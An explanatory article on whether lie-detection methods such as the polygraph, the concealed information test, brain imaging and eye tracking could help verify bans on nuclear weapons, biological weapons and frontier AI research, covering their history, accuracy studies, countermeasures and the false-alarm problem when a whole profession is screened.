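# Lie detection and other technical means of verifying bans on dangerous technology

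## What could lie detection add to the checking of a ban?

A ban on a dangerous technology forbids states, companies or individuals to make, keep, test or study something that could do very great harm. Such bans, some in force and some only proposed, cover nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, dangerous pathogens and the most advanced forms of artificial intelligence (AI). Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party complies with a ban. Most of this evidence comes from sources such as satellite images, seismic records, samples and inventories. Since the 1950s, a handful of researchers have proposed that inspectors also question people who would know about a violation, with the help of a lie-detection test. A lie-detection test is any procedure that infers from a person's body, brain, voice or behaviour whether they believe what they say. The best-known test uses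 a polygraph, which records heart rate, breathing and similar responses while an examiner asks questions.

What inspectors need to find out depends on what the ban prohibits. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) sorts nuclear treaties into non-proliferation treaties, arms limitation treaties between Washington and Moscow, and test bans. Test bans prohibit explosions, which shake the ground and can release radioactive particles. The monitoring network planned for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has 321 stations to detect such signals. Other bans depend on the purpose of an activity, which is harder to detect. DeSutter (2009), a former head of the US State Department's verification bureau, gives the example of the proposed Fissile Material Cutoff Treaty, which would prohibit the production of fissile material (the uranium or plutonium at the core of a bomb) for weapons after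 a certain date. Finding plutonium would therefore not be enough to establish a violation. Inspectors would also need to know when it was made and for what purpose, and no instrument measures purpose. The same problem arises under the Biological Weapons Convention, which permits biological agents for peaceful uses.

Under a two-party treaty, each side checks the other's compliance, partly through "national technical means", the diplomatic term for a state's own satellites, seismometers and signals intelligence. Under a treaty with many members, checking is usually the job of an international body, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for nuclear material or the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.

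Definitions of verification vary in strictness. *AI Verification*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, defines it as determining whether countries' AI systems comply with treaty obligations. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) counts anything that could make one party justifiably more confident that another is following the rules. The looser definition matters for lie detection because a test result that can't determine compliance might still give inspectors a reason to look harder at one laboratory than at another.

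### Correct declarations and complete ones

Arms-control inspection commonly begins with a declaration, in which a party lists its sites, stocks or activities for inspectors to check. The IAEA distinguishes between checking that a declaration is correct and checking that it is complete. It is correct if what it lists is there, in the stated quantity and use, and complete if it omits nothing it should contain.

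Suppose a state declares 200 missiles at five bases. Inspectors can pick a base without warning, count the missiles and compare the count with the list. They do not need to visit every base, because the state does not know which one they will choose and so risks being caught if any entry is false. Now suppose there is a 201st missile in a warehouse that is not on any list. To find it, inspectors would have to sample from the whole country. If 10,000 buildings could hold the missile and inspectors enter 100 of them at random each year, their chance of finding it is 1 per cent a year. An empty building is evidence only about that building. To confirm that the list is complete, inspectors must support the claim that there are no other missiles anywhere in the country, and inspection alone does this badly unless intelligence narrows the search first.

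A cheat can even use the first kind of check to undermine the second. In a comment on Tomasik's *International cooperation vs. AI arms race* (2013), an essay on the forum LessWrong, James Miller, who wrote the book *Singularity Rising*, described a scenario in which a US president considers letting China monitor the American AI programme in exchange for the same access. The president drops the idea because each side would set up a fake programme for the other to watch and continue the real one elsewhere. Checking statements about the fake programme might not expose the cheating, since they could all be correct.

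Scher finds the same division when he asks how governments could check limits on AI research. Some potential violators are companies that the authorities already know about and need to monitor. Others are states that may secretly run prohibited projects in undeclared data centres. He considers these secret data centres the most difficult challenge.

### Why asking people is attractive

Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large, specialised plants, but Shulman and Armstrong pointed out in 2011 that AI research can proceed with just skilled researchers and computing hardware. They concluded that checking an AI agreement would require "incredibly intrusive monitoring" of scientific personnel and computers throughout every participating state.

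Some of this work takes little hardware. Scher cites a 2025 investigation by Barnett, which found that around half of the algorithmic innovations behind two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, had needed less computing capacity than eight H100s, Nvidia chips for AI data centres. Eight such chips are more than an ordinary consumer owns, but Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so anyone trying to reach the frontier also has to test on larger clusters, which are easier to notice.

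There are fewer researchers whose work bears on frontier AI than places where the chips could be. Scher puts their number at thousands or tens of thousands, and calls tens of thousands a reasonable overall estimate. An authority could plausibly list that many people. Inspectors would then have a list to work from, which they don't have when they search for an unlisted building. This advantage lasts only while humans do the research, and Scher expects AI systems to take over much of it, perhaps all.

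People may also know things that leave no trace anywhere else. The NRO, the US agency in charge of spy satellites, has released an undated document whose author feared that satellites had revealed so much of the Soviet Union's geography that other sources were losing interest and money. The author wanted "something to photograph the guy's mind," or failing that, his notebooks.

### Who has proposed it

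The proposal is nearly as old as nuclear arms control. Orlansky (1964), in *An Assessment of Lie Detection Capability*, traces it to a memorandum that Lewis Bohn wrote in January 1956 at RAND, a research corporation that advised the US military. Bohn later called the idea "knowledge detection". Portnoy, in *Arms Control Procedure*, reports that Seymour Melman independently developed a similar plan for inspection through people. RAND's *Psychological inspection* (1960) presents the approach as a supplement to physical inspection. Inspectors would look for violations "in people, not in places", and would question people at various levels who might know of one.

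Gerard (1961), in *To prevent another world war*, proposed a more public scheme in which statesmen speaking officially for their country, in private negotiations or in speeches, would submit to "truth detection" by technicians from an opposing country or the United Nations. Bohn's scheme was meant to uncover violations, while Gerard's would also have let an honest leader prove good faith. This is arguably more ambitious, because the test would have to clear a person and not merely raise a suspicion.

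Orlansky's 1962 study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, which worked for the Pentagon, gives the fullest Cold War account of the case for and against knowledge detection. The Department of Defense declassified most of it two years later. Its argument starts from a deadlock in which the United States would not sign an arms agreement without reliable assurance of compliance, and the Soviet Union would not admit inspectors on the scale this required. Knowledge detection needed access to selected people rather than the whole country. Most key scientists, officers and politicians could be identified, and an agreement could provide for regular questioning of a proportion of them, probably chosen at random. If the questioning showed signs of a violation, inspectors would go to a particular place, so fewer physical inspections could give the same confidence. Questioning might also reveal intentions,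 future plans and new kinds of weapon that nobody had built a sensor for.

Orlansky thought that such a system could work with an imperfect test. A criminal investigator has to be right about one suspect, whereas an arms inspector wants leads, which are more credible when several people's results point to them. Suppose a test flags only 30 per cent of the people who lie about a violation, and inspectors question five of them. If the results are independent, the chance that the test flags at least one person is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent. But testing more people also produces more false alarms among the truthful, and the results may not be independent. Orlansky doubted whether leaders would show any sign of deception when they misled foreigners in what they took to be their country's interest. If that conviction keeps one official calm, it may keep all five calm, and then testing all five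 adds very little to testing one.

His other objections would apply even if the instrument were reliable. A government could keep its leaders ignorant of a secret programme, so they would have no need to lie. There was also no evidence that Moscow would accept having its scientists questioned any more readily than having its factories inspected. Here he seems to judge the proposal by its own purpose, since it favoured questioning people because the Soviet Union had refused access to places.

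For AI, the idea reappeared in discussions of what proponents call an intelligence explosion, a very rapid advance driven by AI systems that improve their successors. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion says that a paper by Carl Shulman suggested lie detection and other "advanced transparency measures", and doubts that governments would tolerate them. Tomasik's essay cites Shulman's *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009), but its abstract, which compares the control of such software with the history of nuclear weapons, does not mention lie detection, so the attribution rests on the commenter's word. Another proposal would give brain-scan tests to researchers working on human-level AI and ask them whether they are spies, or whether they would respect democratic values if AI gave them great power. The second question is about character and future conduct, so a sincere answer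 that is true today could be false in five years.

Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, has given lie detection its most definite place in a scheme for verifying limits on AI. His paper lists 28 mechanisms for checking restrictions on AI research, grouped by target and ordered within each group by priority, based on an informal judgement of costs and benefits. "Polygraphs and lie detection" ranks seventh of the eight mechanisms for covert projects, above only sting operations. Whistleblowers rank first and ordinary interviews fourth. A public order from national leaders to obey the ban also ranks above the polygraph, though Scher says it is not verification in the usual sense. Scher left the least promising ideas out of the list, so lie detection did pass a first selection.

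Scher recommends that governments sponsor research into lie detection and use it as an added layer of screening in conversations with high-risk researchers and with officials likely to know of a covert project. He argues that better tests would make interviews, meetings and public statements more credible, and that even a weak signal could prompt further investigation. Bohn and Gerard had also called for a research programme. In 1962 Orlansky found that agencies in the Department of Defense had carried out about 200,000 polygraph examinations in ten years without compiling the data to show how well they worked. More than sixty years later, Scher notes that the CIA and the NSA require the polygraph for all their personnel, although scientists have not established that it is a reliable screening tool. This precedent is also domestic. An intelligence agency can refuse its own employees a job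 or a clearance, but an inspector has no such power over another country's scientists.

### Four conditions for exposing a violation

For a lie-detection test to expose a violation, four things have to happen:

1. Inspectors question someone who took part in the prohibited work.
2. That person knows that the work broke a rule.
3. The test registers the lie when the person denies it.
4. The result arrives while there is still time to act.

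Because all four have to hold, the chance of success is a product:

P(exposure) = P(a participant is among those questioned) × P(that person knows) × P(the test registers the lie) × P(the result is in time)

Each factor after the first assumes that the earlier conditions hold. With invented values of 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7, the product is about 0.17. A perfect lie detector would raise the third factor to 1 and the product to 0.21. With these values, inspectors would still miss almost four violations in five, and they would gain more by finding the right people to question. The results depend on the values chosen, but the product can never exceed its smallest factor.

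Inspectors have the most trouble reaching a participant when they are checking whether every project has been declared. They can list the employees of a declared laboratory, but a covert project may employ people who are on no list. Questioning only listed people would miss such a project, even if it had hundreds of staff. The obvious remedy is to question everyone with the relevant skills, but inspectors would then be screening a whole profession in which nearly everybody is innocent.

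Even when inspectors question the right person, that person may not know whether the work broke the ban. A technician may see only a fragment of the work, and a researcher may sincerely think that an experiment is permitted when the rules are unclear. Both would pass a test of sincerity, even if their answers were wrong. If an AI system did the research, its human supervisor may not know what it did, which raises the question of whether inspectors can interview the system itself.

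Only the third condition concerns the instrument. It raises the question of how lie-detection tests work and how accurate they are, including against people who try to defeat them. It also assumes that the person agrees to answer, since a test can't detect a lie if the person refuses to speak. That leads to the older question of whether anyone can make an unwilling person tell the truth. Some people will also admit the violation when asked, and a confession that an ordinary interview would have produced doesn't show that the polygraph helped. Orlansky noted that nobody knew how much the polygraph added to an interrogation without one.

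How soon a violation must be detected depends on the technology. According to an article in War on the Rocks, an online defence journal, one question for any AI verification scheme is whether detection would come soon enough to be useful. Shulman and Armstrong argue that other states can punish a violation of a nuclear agreement after the fact, but a state that secretly set off an intelligence explosion might become strong enough to withstand the sanctions. A suspicious polygraph chart would not justify sanctions by itself. Inspectors would first have to confirm the suspicion at a site or in a computer's records, which would use up some of the warning time. So even a perfect lie detector might not be enough, and its value would depend on which physical and digital checks were ready to follow up its findings.

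## How do lie-detection tests work, and how accurate are they?

Suppose inspectors question someone who took part in prohibited work, and that person knowingly denies it. A lie-detection test measures something such as sweat, a pause before an answer or blood flow in the brain, and an examiner or a computer infers from it that the person is lying. The measurement is rarely the problem. In *The Polygraph*, a debate that CREST, a British centre for security research, held in front of practitioners, the psychologist Aldert Vrij and the forensic psychiatrist Don Grubin disagreed about much, but both accepted that the equipment was not at fault.

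The inference is much harder, because nobody has found a bodily signal that occurs only when people lie. A person's pulse can quicken because they are lying, fear they won't be believed, or feel insulted by the question. According to *Psychobiological Correlates of Instructed Deceptive Responding* (2026), a study of brain waves, researchers must rely on indirect signs of emotion and mental effort. Some writers within the polygraph profession now accept this too. *Toward a New Paradigm in Deception Detection* (Glomb, 2026), published in the journal *European Polygraph*, argues that the recordings show how a person appraises a question, and that examiners should stop treating them as direct indicators of deception.

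### Judging without instruments

An inspector without equipment can only watch and listen. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of deception judgments*, combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges who tried to tell lies from truths in real time without aids or training. On average, the judges were right 54 per cent of the time. They recognised 61 per cent of truths but only 47 per cent of lies. Because they mistook the other 39 per cent of truths for lies, they were only about 1.2 times as likely to call a false statement a lie as to call a true one a lie.

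Choosing better judges would not help much. Science News' *Lie defectives* describes Bond and DePaulo's later analysis of individual scores. The best judge was right about 75 per cent of the time, but with so many participants, somebody would have scored that well by guessing. Experienced judges did no better than inexperienced ones. Police officers are also right about 54 per cent of the time, according to a review by the psychologist Charles Honts and two colleagues, though they are biased towards disbelief and the public towards belief.

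One possible reason is that people watch for the wrong signs. Another is that there are few valid signs. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) compares these two explanations. *I Told You So!* (2026) cites an earlier review of 158 supposed cues to lying, such as fidgeting or looking away, which found that nearly 75 per cent were unrelated to deception and most of the rest were only weakly related. If that is right, teaching inspectors to ignore the useless cues would leave them with little to rely on.

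People's words seem to be a better guide to whether they are lying than their behavior while speaking. Liars tend to give fewer details and contradict themselves more often. In arms control, however, an official may leave out details because they are legitimate military secrets, so a lack of detail would not distinguish a violator from an official protecting those secrets.

### The polygraph and the comparison question

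A polygraph records heart rate and breathing, and usually sweating and blood pressure. Some people react strongly to everything and others to very little, so the examiner needs a baseline for each person. The most widely used format, the comparison question test, provides one by mixing relevant questions with comparison questions. Relevant questions, such as "Did you help to build the undeclared reactor?", concern the matter under investigation. Comparison questions, such as "Have you ever deceived someone who trusted you?", concern vaguer misconduct that almost everyone has committed. Vrij explains that the examiner leads people to think admitting this misconduct would make them look guilty of the real offence. Even an innocent person will then deny it, probably falsely.

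Examiners expect an innocent person to react more strongly to the comparison question, because her answer to it is her only lie. A guilty person lies in answer to both questions, but the relevant question threatens him more, so examiners expect him to react more strongly to that one.

This method can fail because an innocent engineer whom inspectors suspect of building an illegal reactor may find that accusation far more alarming than a question about old deceptions. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review by a committee of American scientists, cites evidence that truthful people may react as examiners expect liars to if others already believe them guilty. Scientists from a distrusted country would often be in that position when foreign inspectors tested them.

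The examiner's opinion may also affect the result. Vrij says that examiners who think a suspect is guilty put more stress on the relevant questions, which makes the suspect more likely to fail. The National Research Council found very little research on this. In one small study of 28 examinations, setting examiners' expectations beforehand made no discernible difference.

Vrij objects more broadly that no solid theory explains why the test works, and the committee also called its theoretical basis weak. Grubin disagrees, arguing that it is theory enough that people respond more strongly to events they have lived through than to mere accusations. Vrij compares the test to an airport scanner whose operators don't know which dangerous materials it detects. The comparison fits arms control well, because inspectors would have few known violators on whom to check their tests, whereas police can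 sometimes learn from a later confession or a DNA match whether a test was right. Without a theory, inspectors could not predict when the test would fail.

### What the accuracy index means

The committee summarised accuracy in an index that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination. Each possible pass mark has a sensitivity, which is the share of liars the test flags, and a false-positive rate, which is the share of truthful people it flags. The index is the area under the curve that plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate across all pass marks. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen liar produces a more suspicious chart than a randomly chosen truthful person.

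The National Research Council found 52 usable sets of laboratory data, covering 3,099 examinations. Their median accuracy index was 0.86, and the middle half lay between 0.81 and 0.91. Only seven sets of field data met the committee's minimum standards. These covered 582 tests from the files of police forces and polygraph examiners, and their median index was 0.89.

An index of 0.86 does not mean the test is right 86 per cent of the time. An examiner who wants to flag fewer truthful people has to let more liars pass. The table shows how steep this trade-off is, assuming for simplicity that the scores of liars and truthful people follow bell curves of equal width. The first row shows Bond and DePaulo's unaided judges on the same scale.

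| Accuracy index | Liars flagged if 10% of truthful people are flagged | Liars flagged if 1% of truthful people are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.56 (unaided judges) | 14% | 2% |
| 0.81 | 48% | 14% |
| 0.86 (laboratory median) | 60% | 21% |
| 0.91 | 73% | 33% |

The polygraph does much better than an unaided judge, but a cautious examiner who accepts a false-positive rate of only 1 per cent would still miss about four liars in five. Individual studies varied more than the table suggests. At a false-positive rate of about 10 per cent, the share of liars detected ranged from 43 per cent in one study to 100 per cent in another. The committee found that test format, sample size and funding source explained little of this variation, and that accuracy was no higher in newer studies than in older ones. An inspectorate that adopted the polygraph could not predict where in that range its own results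 would fall.

### The dispute since 2003

*A comprehensive meta-analysis of the comparison question polygraph test* (Honts, Thurber and Handler, 2021) covers 138 datasets, 59 of them too recent for the committee to have used, with 11,053 decisions in total. Its overall result converts to an accuracy index of 0.91. Honts and his colleagues also found an average sensitivity of 88 per cent and an average false-positive rate of 16 per cent, but warned that both averages were suspect because the studies scored the charts differently. In 11 studies near the median, examiners were right in 86 per cent of the cases they decided. They reached no decision on 18 per cent of the innocent people and 10 per cent of the guilty. Handler works for Converus, a company that sells lie-detection tests.

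Iacono and Ben-Shakhar (2019), in *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique*, reviewed the research published since the committee's report and reached a much less favourable conclusion. They found that the quality of the research had changed little and that the committee's main conclusions still stood, including that the test does better than chance but has an unknown error rate. They also rejected the claim that the committee's figures support an accuracy of 90 per cent.

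The two camps differ most over how far to trust the field studies. Honts and colleagues, who preferred to measure accuracy by the correlation between guilt and test outcome, found a higher correlation in the field (0.76) than in experiments (0.64). Accuracy also rose when the people taking the test had more at stake. Honts and colleagues infer that critics are wrong to dismiss laboratory results, which may even understate the tests' accuracy.

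But the field result could come from the way researchers establish who was guilty. They often rely on confessions, and a suspect may confess because he failed the test. In an invented example, 100 guilty suspects take a polygraph and 60 fail. Interrogators press those 60, and 30 confess. Nobody presses the 40 who passed, and only two of them confess later. A researcher who counts only confirmed cases will find 32 guilty people, of whom 30 failed, and report a sensitivity of 94 per cent when the true figure is 60 per cent. Errors with innocent people can also go uncounted, because an innocent person who fails has nothing to confess and the case may stay unsolved. Field studies could therefore report better results than experiments even if the test worked worse in the field, although this does not show that Honts and colleagues are wrong.

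### From a mock theft to a real inspection

In a typical experiment, a researcher tells half the participants to commit a mock theft and then deny it, so the researcher knows who is guilty. A mock thief has one recent, memorable act to hide, and little happens if the examiner catches him. Someone who has worked on a secret weapons programme may be hiding years of activity, and could go to prison for admitting it.

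The higher stakes might make the test more accurate, by making liars react more strongly, or less accurate, by frightening truthful people into reacting like liars. The committee thought that neither theory nor data settled the question. Only one of the experiments it reviewed had stakes that would matter to the participants later, and it was too small to be useful.

The committee still concluded that its figures most likely overstate accuracy in the field, partly because medical diagnostic tests seldom work as well in ordinary use as in the first trials, where expert technicians examine clear-cut cases under the best conditions. Polygraph experiments have the same advantages. They also tend to use students or military trainees from one country, so they provide little evidence of how a test would work on foreign scientists. The committee mentioned an unpublished set of American training examinations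 in which truthful black examinees failed significantly more often than truthful white ones. Other data showed no such difference, and the committee judged that researchers had hardly studied the question.

There is even less evidence on screening, which means testing many people without a specific suspicion against any of them. All 57 studies that the National Research Council used to estimate accuracy concerned specific incidents, and only four imitated screening by following a staged incident with general questions. General questions are harder to answer truthfully. "Have you ever taken part in prohibited research?" could refer to working in a secret laboratory or to filing a form late, so two people who had done the same thing might reasonably give different answers.

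The most encouraging of these studies tested a method that the US Department of Energy used to screen its employees for espionage and sabotage. It reported an index of 0.90, with a sensitivity of about 85 per cent and a false-positive rate of about 22 per cent. But the examiners learned at once when they had flagged a truthful person. They could then look for another explanation for the reaction, and if they found one, the researchers could drop that person from the study. This made the false-positive rate look lower than it was. In an experiment by Barland, Honts and Barger, the examiners missed 66 per cent of the guilty. The only data from real screening came from 769 tests of applicants for security jobs at Atlanta's airport. Those tests had an index of 0.81, but the study did not meet the committee's quality standards.

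In several of the screening studies, examiners also could not tell which question a person had lied about, even when they correctly picked out the liar. The National Research Council remarked that an examiner deciding which question to follow up might do as well by flipping a coin. This weakens Orlansky's and Scher's argument that even an imperfect test could produce leads. If a nuclear engineer fails a test with questions about enrichment, weapon design and foreign suppliers, inspectors might not know which of the three to investigate.

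### Testing for recognition

The concealed information test, also known as the guilty knowledge test, checks whether a person recognizes details of a crime, without directly accusing them. The examiner presents one true detail among several plausible false ones, such as the stolen gold ring among earrings, a necklace, a brooch and a bracelet. People react automatically to things that are significant to them, a response psychologists call the orienting response. The thief should therefore react more to the ring than to the other items, while a person who knows nothing about the theft has no reason to.

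With six options, an innocent person has a 1 in 6 chance of reacting most strongly to the right one. With two such questions, the chance of doing so both times is 1 in 36. *Evaluating eye-tracking as a method for deception detection against the polygraph* (Celniak, Słapczyńska and colleagues, 2026) gives four details as the minimum for an examination that relies on the concealed information test alone, and the chance of four accidental matches is 1 in 1,296. These figures assume that the options look equally plausible to an innocent person and that the reactions are independent. Even so, the examiner can estimate the risk of a false accusation in advance, which the comparison question test does not allow. Vrij calls the concealed information test the best polygraph test available.

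The concealed information test has only a small measured advantage over the comparison question test. The National Research Council found a median accuracy index of 0.88 in 13 sets of data for the concealed information test, against 0.85 in 37 sets for the comparison question test, and the difference was not statistically significant. *Emerging Neurotechnologies for Lie-Detection* (Wolpe, Foster and Langleben, 2005) converted the results of an earlier review into sensitivities of 70 to 85 per cent, with false-positive rates of 15 to 30 per cent. Results were best for mock crimes and worst for hidden playing cards. Honts and colleagues, who favour the comparison question test, object that nobody has established the concealed information test's accuracy outside the laboratory, and that it misses many guilty people in the field data. Only Japan uses it widely in criminal cases, about 5,000 times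 a year, which Honts and colleagues estimate at 0.6 per cent of the crimes investigated there in 2018.

When verifying a ban, the larger difficulty is finding a detail to ask about. Police investigating a theft know what was taken, but inspectors looking for a secret project may not know any detail that only its staff would recognise. The test could be useful if intelligence agencies had already supplied something, such as a photograph of an unlisted building, and inspectors wanted to know whether a certain official had seen the building before. Recognition would still not prove a violation, since the official might have seen the building in a newspaper or driven past it.

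### Measuring the brain

Brain-based tests aim to detect lying more directly than tests that measure sweat. But many of them use the same questions as older tests and change only the measurement, as Wolpe and colleagues point out, so better sensors don't fix the problems caused by badly chosen questions.

Brain-wave tests usually check whether a person recognises something. Electrodes on the scalp pick up a voltage change, called the P300, some 300 to 500 milliseconds after the person sees something novel or significant. Lawrence Farwell marketed one such test as "brain fingerprinting" and used it on Terry Harrington, who was trying to overturn a conviction in Iowa 23 years after the crime. Farwell showed him phrases such as "parked cars" and "weeds and grass", and concluded that he had no memory of the scene. The state replied that such general phrases could prove very little after so long.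 The judge indicated that the evidence would not have changed his decision. Harrington later won a new trial because a witness had recanted. Wolpe and colleagues add that other scientists could not check the method because Farwell had not disclosed how he analysed the signals.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen in the brain, an indirect sign of nerve cell activity. *Advanced neuroimaging and criminal interrogation in lie detection* (2024) describes two ways to use it. An examiner can look for signs that a person recognises a place, or for signs of conflict, on the theory that the truth comes to mind first and a liar has to suppress it. But a truthful official working out what she may reveal could also be holding something back, and a liar who has told the same story for years might have very little left to suppress.

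Brain-imaging researchers have had more success finding average differences between lying and truthful answers in a group than telling whether a particular person is lying, which a group average doesn't settle. Most studies found extra activity in parts of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, when people lied or hid what they knew. However, *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test* (2012) notes that even experiments with similar procedures failed to fully reproduce one another's findings. A judge in Maryland refused to admit an fMRI test in a murder trial because scientists did not generally accept the method, and *fMRI and Lie Detection*, a briefing for lawyers, reports that the scientific consensus has not changed since. According to *Polygraphy vs fMRI in Lie Detection* (2016), polygraphy was still the only biological method of lie detection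 in practical use.

### Eyes, voices and machine learning

Celniak and colleagues published one of the better recent trials in June 2026. They randomly assigned 39 people, mostly students and staff of a university in Kraków, to a guilty or an innocent group. The 20 guilty participants took a key from a lecturer's jacket, entered his office and copied examination questions from his email account. Everyone then took a concealed information test twice, once with a polygraph and once with a camera that tracked their eyes, in random order. A machine-learning program classified the eye movements, on the principle that people look at familiar things differently from unfamiliar ones.

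The eye-tracking program was right about 94.9 per cent of the participants and the polygraph examiner about 88.2 per cent. These percentages correspond to 37 correct results out of 39 for the program and 30 out of 34 for the examiner, who could not reach a conclusion on the other five people. Counting those five as failures would lower his figure to about 77 per cent. With so few participants, the program's true accuracy could plausibly lie anywhere between about 83 and 99 per cent. The researchers also used the same group to develop the program and to assess it. The participants took the tests right after the theft, and their reward was a laboratory tour and the chance to take a polygraph test. The trial is good evidence that eye movements can reveal fresh memories of a known event, but it has little bearing on old secrets that the examiner knows nothing about.

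Voice stress analysis is meant to detect lies from changes in a speaker's voice. In 2008 JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the US Department of Defense, reviewed this and other techniques in a report that the department kept from the public until 2021. Aftergood (2021), in *Quest for Truth*, reports that the panel called voice stress analysis "useless" and said a foil-covered cardboard box would cost much less and might frighten people into honesty equally well. The panel also considered radar, thermal cameras, eye tracking and lasers that measure heartbeat from a distance. It found most of them unproven as lie detectors and none of them mature. The Kraków trial has since added some support for eye tracking, but only at close range and when there is a specific event to ask about.

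JASON also found no scientific evidence that any method could detect intentions or predict behaviour. That counts against using brain scans to predict how AI researchers would behave if they gained great power.

Newer systems use machine learning to look for patterns in speech, facial movement and posture that a person would miss. *Multimodal Behavioral Sensors for Lie Detection* (2025) applies this approach to video and sound. *Leveraging natural language processing, machine learning, and a knowledge-grounded language model* (2026) focuses on wording, on the theory that the stress of lying interferes with planning sentences. The article puts the accuracy of trained forensic professionals at about 59 per cent, so even a modestly accurate program could outperform them.

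Developers need many recordings reliably labelled as true or false to train such a program. If they record volunteers told to lie, the program learns what instructed lying looks like. If they use recordings from court cases, the labels depend on verdicts that may be wrong, and the program may pick up differences between defendants and witnesses that have nothing to do with honesty. Stress is also a poor sign of lying when truthful people have reason to be nervous, as they would in front of foreign inspectors. A program trained on American speakers could easily flag the habits of another language as signs of lying.

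Discern Science, which markets a virtual border guard called Avatar, has claimed 83 to 85 per cent accuracy in preliminary studies, and the developers of Silent Talker, which analyses small movements of the face, have claimed 75 per cent. A claim of 99 per cent would far exceed the typical result of any method described here, and would need a large trial to support it. Even a test that made no mistakes on 39 people could have a true error rate as high as 7 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent, a company would need about 300 correct results in a row, from people who had played no part in developing the test and with no inconclusive cases left out.

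### When people try to defeat the test

The figures so far come mostly from people who had no training in defeating the test. Countermeasures, meaning anything a person does to change the result, can reduce accuracy a great deal. *Lying in the scanner* (Ganis, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2011) gives the clearest numbers. Its fMRI test for concealed information classified every participant correctly at first, but only about 33 per cent after they had learned countermeasures. *Brain imaging lie detector can be beaten with simple techniques, research shows*, from the University of Plymouth, later confirmed that purely mental techniques can defeat an fMRI test.

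Brain-wave tests have held up better against attempts to defeat them. *Evidence of memory from brain data* reports that one version still caught more than 80 per cent of guilty participants who had trained to defeat it, compared with more than 90 per cent without such training. In *The effect of mental countermeasures on a novel brain‐based feedback concealed information test*, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2022) told participants during the test how well they were hiding what they knew, and measured their brains' response to this feedback. Countermeasures weakened the usual sign of recognition, but the response to the feedback still gave an accuracy index of 0.86. This matches the median for the polygraph with people who were not trying to defeat it, but it comes from a single experiment.

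Experiments by Honts and others found that brief training in countermeasures could substantially reduce the polygraph's chance of catching a liar. Examiners were poor at spotting countermeasures in most of these experiments, although some claim they can do it, and the National Research Council found no evidence that they could detect mental countermeasures. Most of this work came from one group of researchers and used mock crimes, so the effect on a real examination could be larger or smaller. Some truthful people also try countermeasures because they are afraid of failing, and a few experiments suggest that this can make them look more deceptive.

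A government running a covert weapons programme would have more reason to prepare its staff for the test than any volunteer in these experiments had to prepare, and far more money and time to do it. The National Research Council's committee thought it reasonable to expect foreign intelligence services to train their agents to pass the polygraph. It found no published research on people with that much motivation and training, and US agencies produced no classified studies of countermeasures when the Council asked for them.

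## What happens when a whole profession is screened?

Inspectors who fear that somebody is breaking the ban but have no particular suspect may want to test everyone with the skills to break it. Nearly all of those people will be innocent, so almost all of the resulting accusations can be false, even if the test works tolerably well on a few suspects.

### From accuracy to predictive value

An inspector with a list of people who failed a test needs to know what share of them are violators. This share is the test's predictive value. It depends on the test's sensitivity and false-positive rate, and also on the base rate, which is the share of violators among everyone tested.

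Call the base rate b, the sensitivity s and the false-positive rate f. Out of N people, the test flags N × b × s violators and N × (1 − b) × f truthful people. N cancels out, which leaves:

Predictive value = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

The calculation is easier in odds. Failing the test multiplies the odds that someone is a violator by s/f, the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate. If the sensitivity is 80 per cent and the false-positive rate is 16 per cent, that ratio is 5. For a suspect whom the police already think is as likely guilty as not, failing raises the odds from 1:1 to 5:1, a probability of 83 per cent. For an employee of an agency where one person in a thousand is a spy, the same result on the same test raises the odds from 1:999 to 5:999, a probability of about half of one per cent.

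The National Research Council calculated this second case for a hypothetical group of 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies. It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, which it thought was higher than anyone could expect from the polygraph in practice.

| Setting | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Share of failures who are spies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 8 of 10 | 1,598 of 9,990 | 0.5% |
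| Strict | 2 of 10 | 39 of 9,990 | 5% |

At the sensitive setting, 1,606 people fail, including the eight spies. CBS News' *Not Close Enough For Government Work* and the Washington Post's *Are Polygraphs Lying?* both wrongly gave 1,606 as the number of loyal employees who would fail.

The strict setting has much better overall accuracy, classifying more than 99.5 per cent of the employees correctly, but it passes eight of the ten spies. An examiner who declared everybody loyal without testing anyone would be right about 99.9 per cent of them, so the overall percentage of correct results is a poor measure of how well a screening test works.

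The National Research Council calculated that with a less accurate test, with an index of 0.80, catching eight spies would mean flagging at least 3,616 loyal employees. But the base rate matters far more than the accuracy. In a group of 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty, between 83 and 98 per cent of those who failed the 0.90 test would be guilty, depending on the setting. The dispute over the polygraph's accuracy therefore matters less for screening than one might expect. Even with the averages that Honts and colleagues reported, failing the test would multiply the odds of guilt by only 5.5 instead of 5.

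### Fifty thousand AI researchers

Scher estimated that tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to frontier AI. Suppose that a treaty body tests 50,000 of them and that 20 are secretly doing prohibited work. The 20 is invented, since nobody could know the true figure in advance. With the same sensitivity and false-positive rate as before, the test flags 16 of the violators and 7,997 of the 49,980 others. About one in 500 of the people flagged is a violator.

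Even a far better test would flag mostly innocent people. With a sensitivity of 99 per cent and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, it would flag nearly all 20 violators along with 500 truthful researchers, so about 4 per cent of those flagged would be violators. Nobody has shown that any lie-detection test performs this well in the field. For half of those flagged to be violators, a test with 80 per cent sensitivity would need a false-positive rate of about 0.03 per cent, or one false alarm for every 3,100 truthful people. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate was that low, the test's developers would have to test more than 9,000 truthful people without a false alarm.

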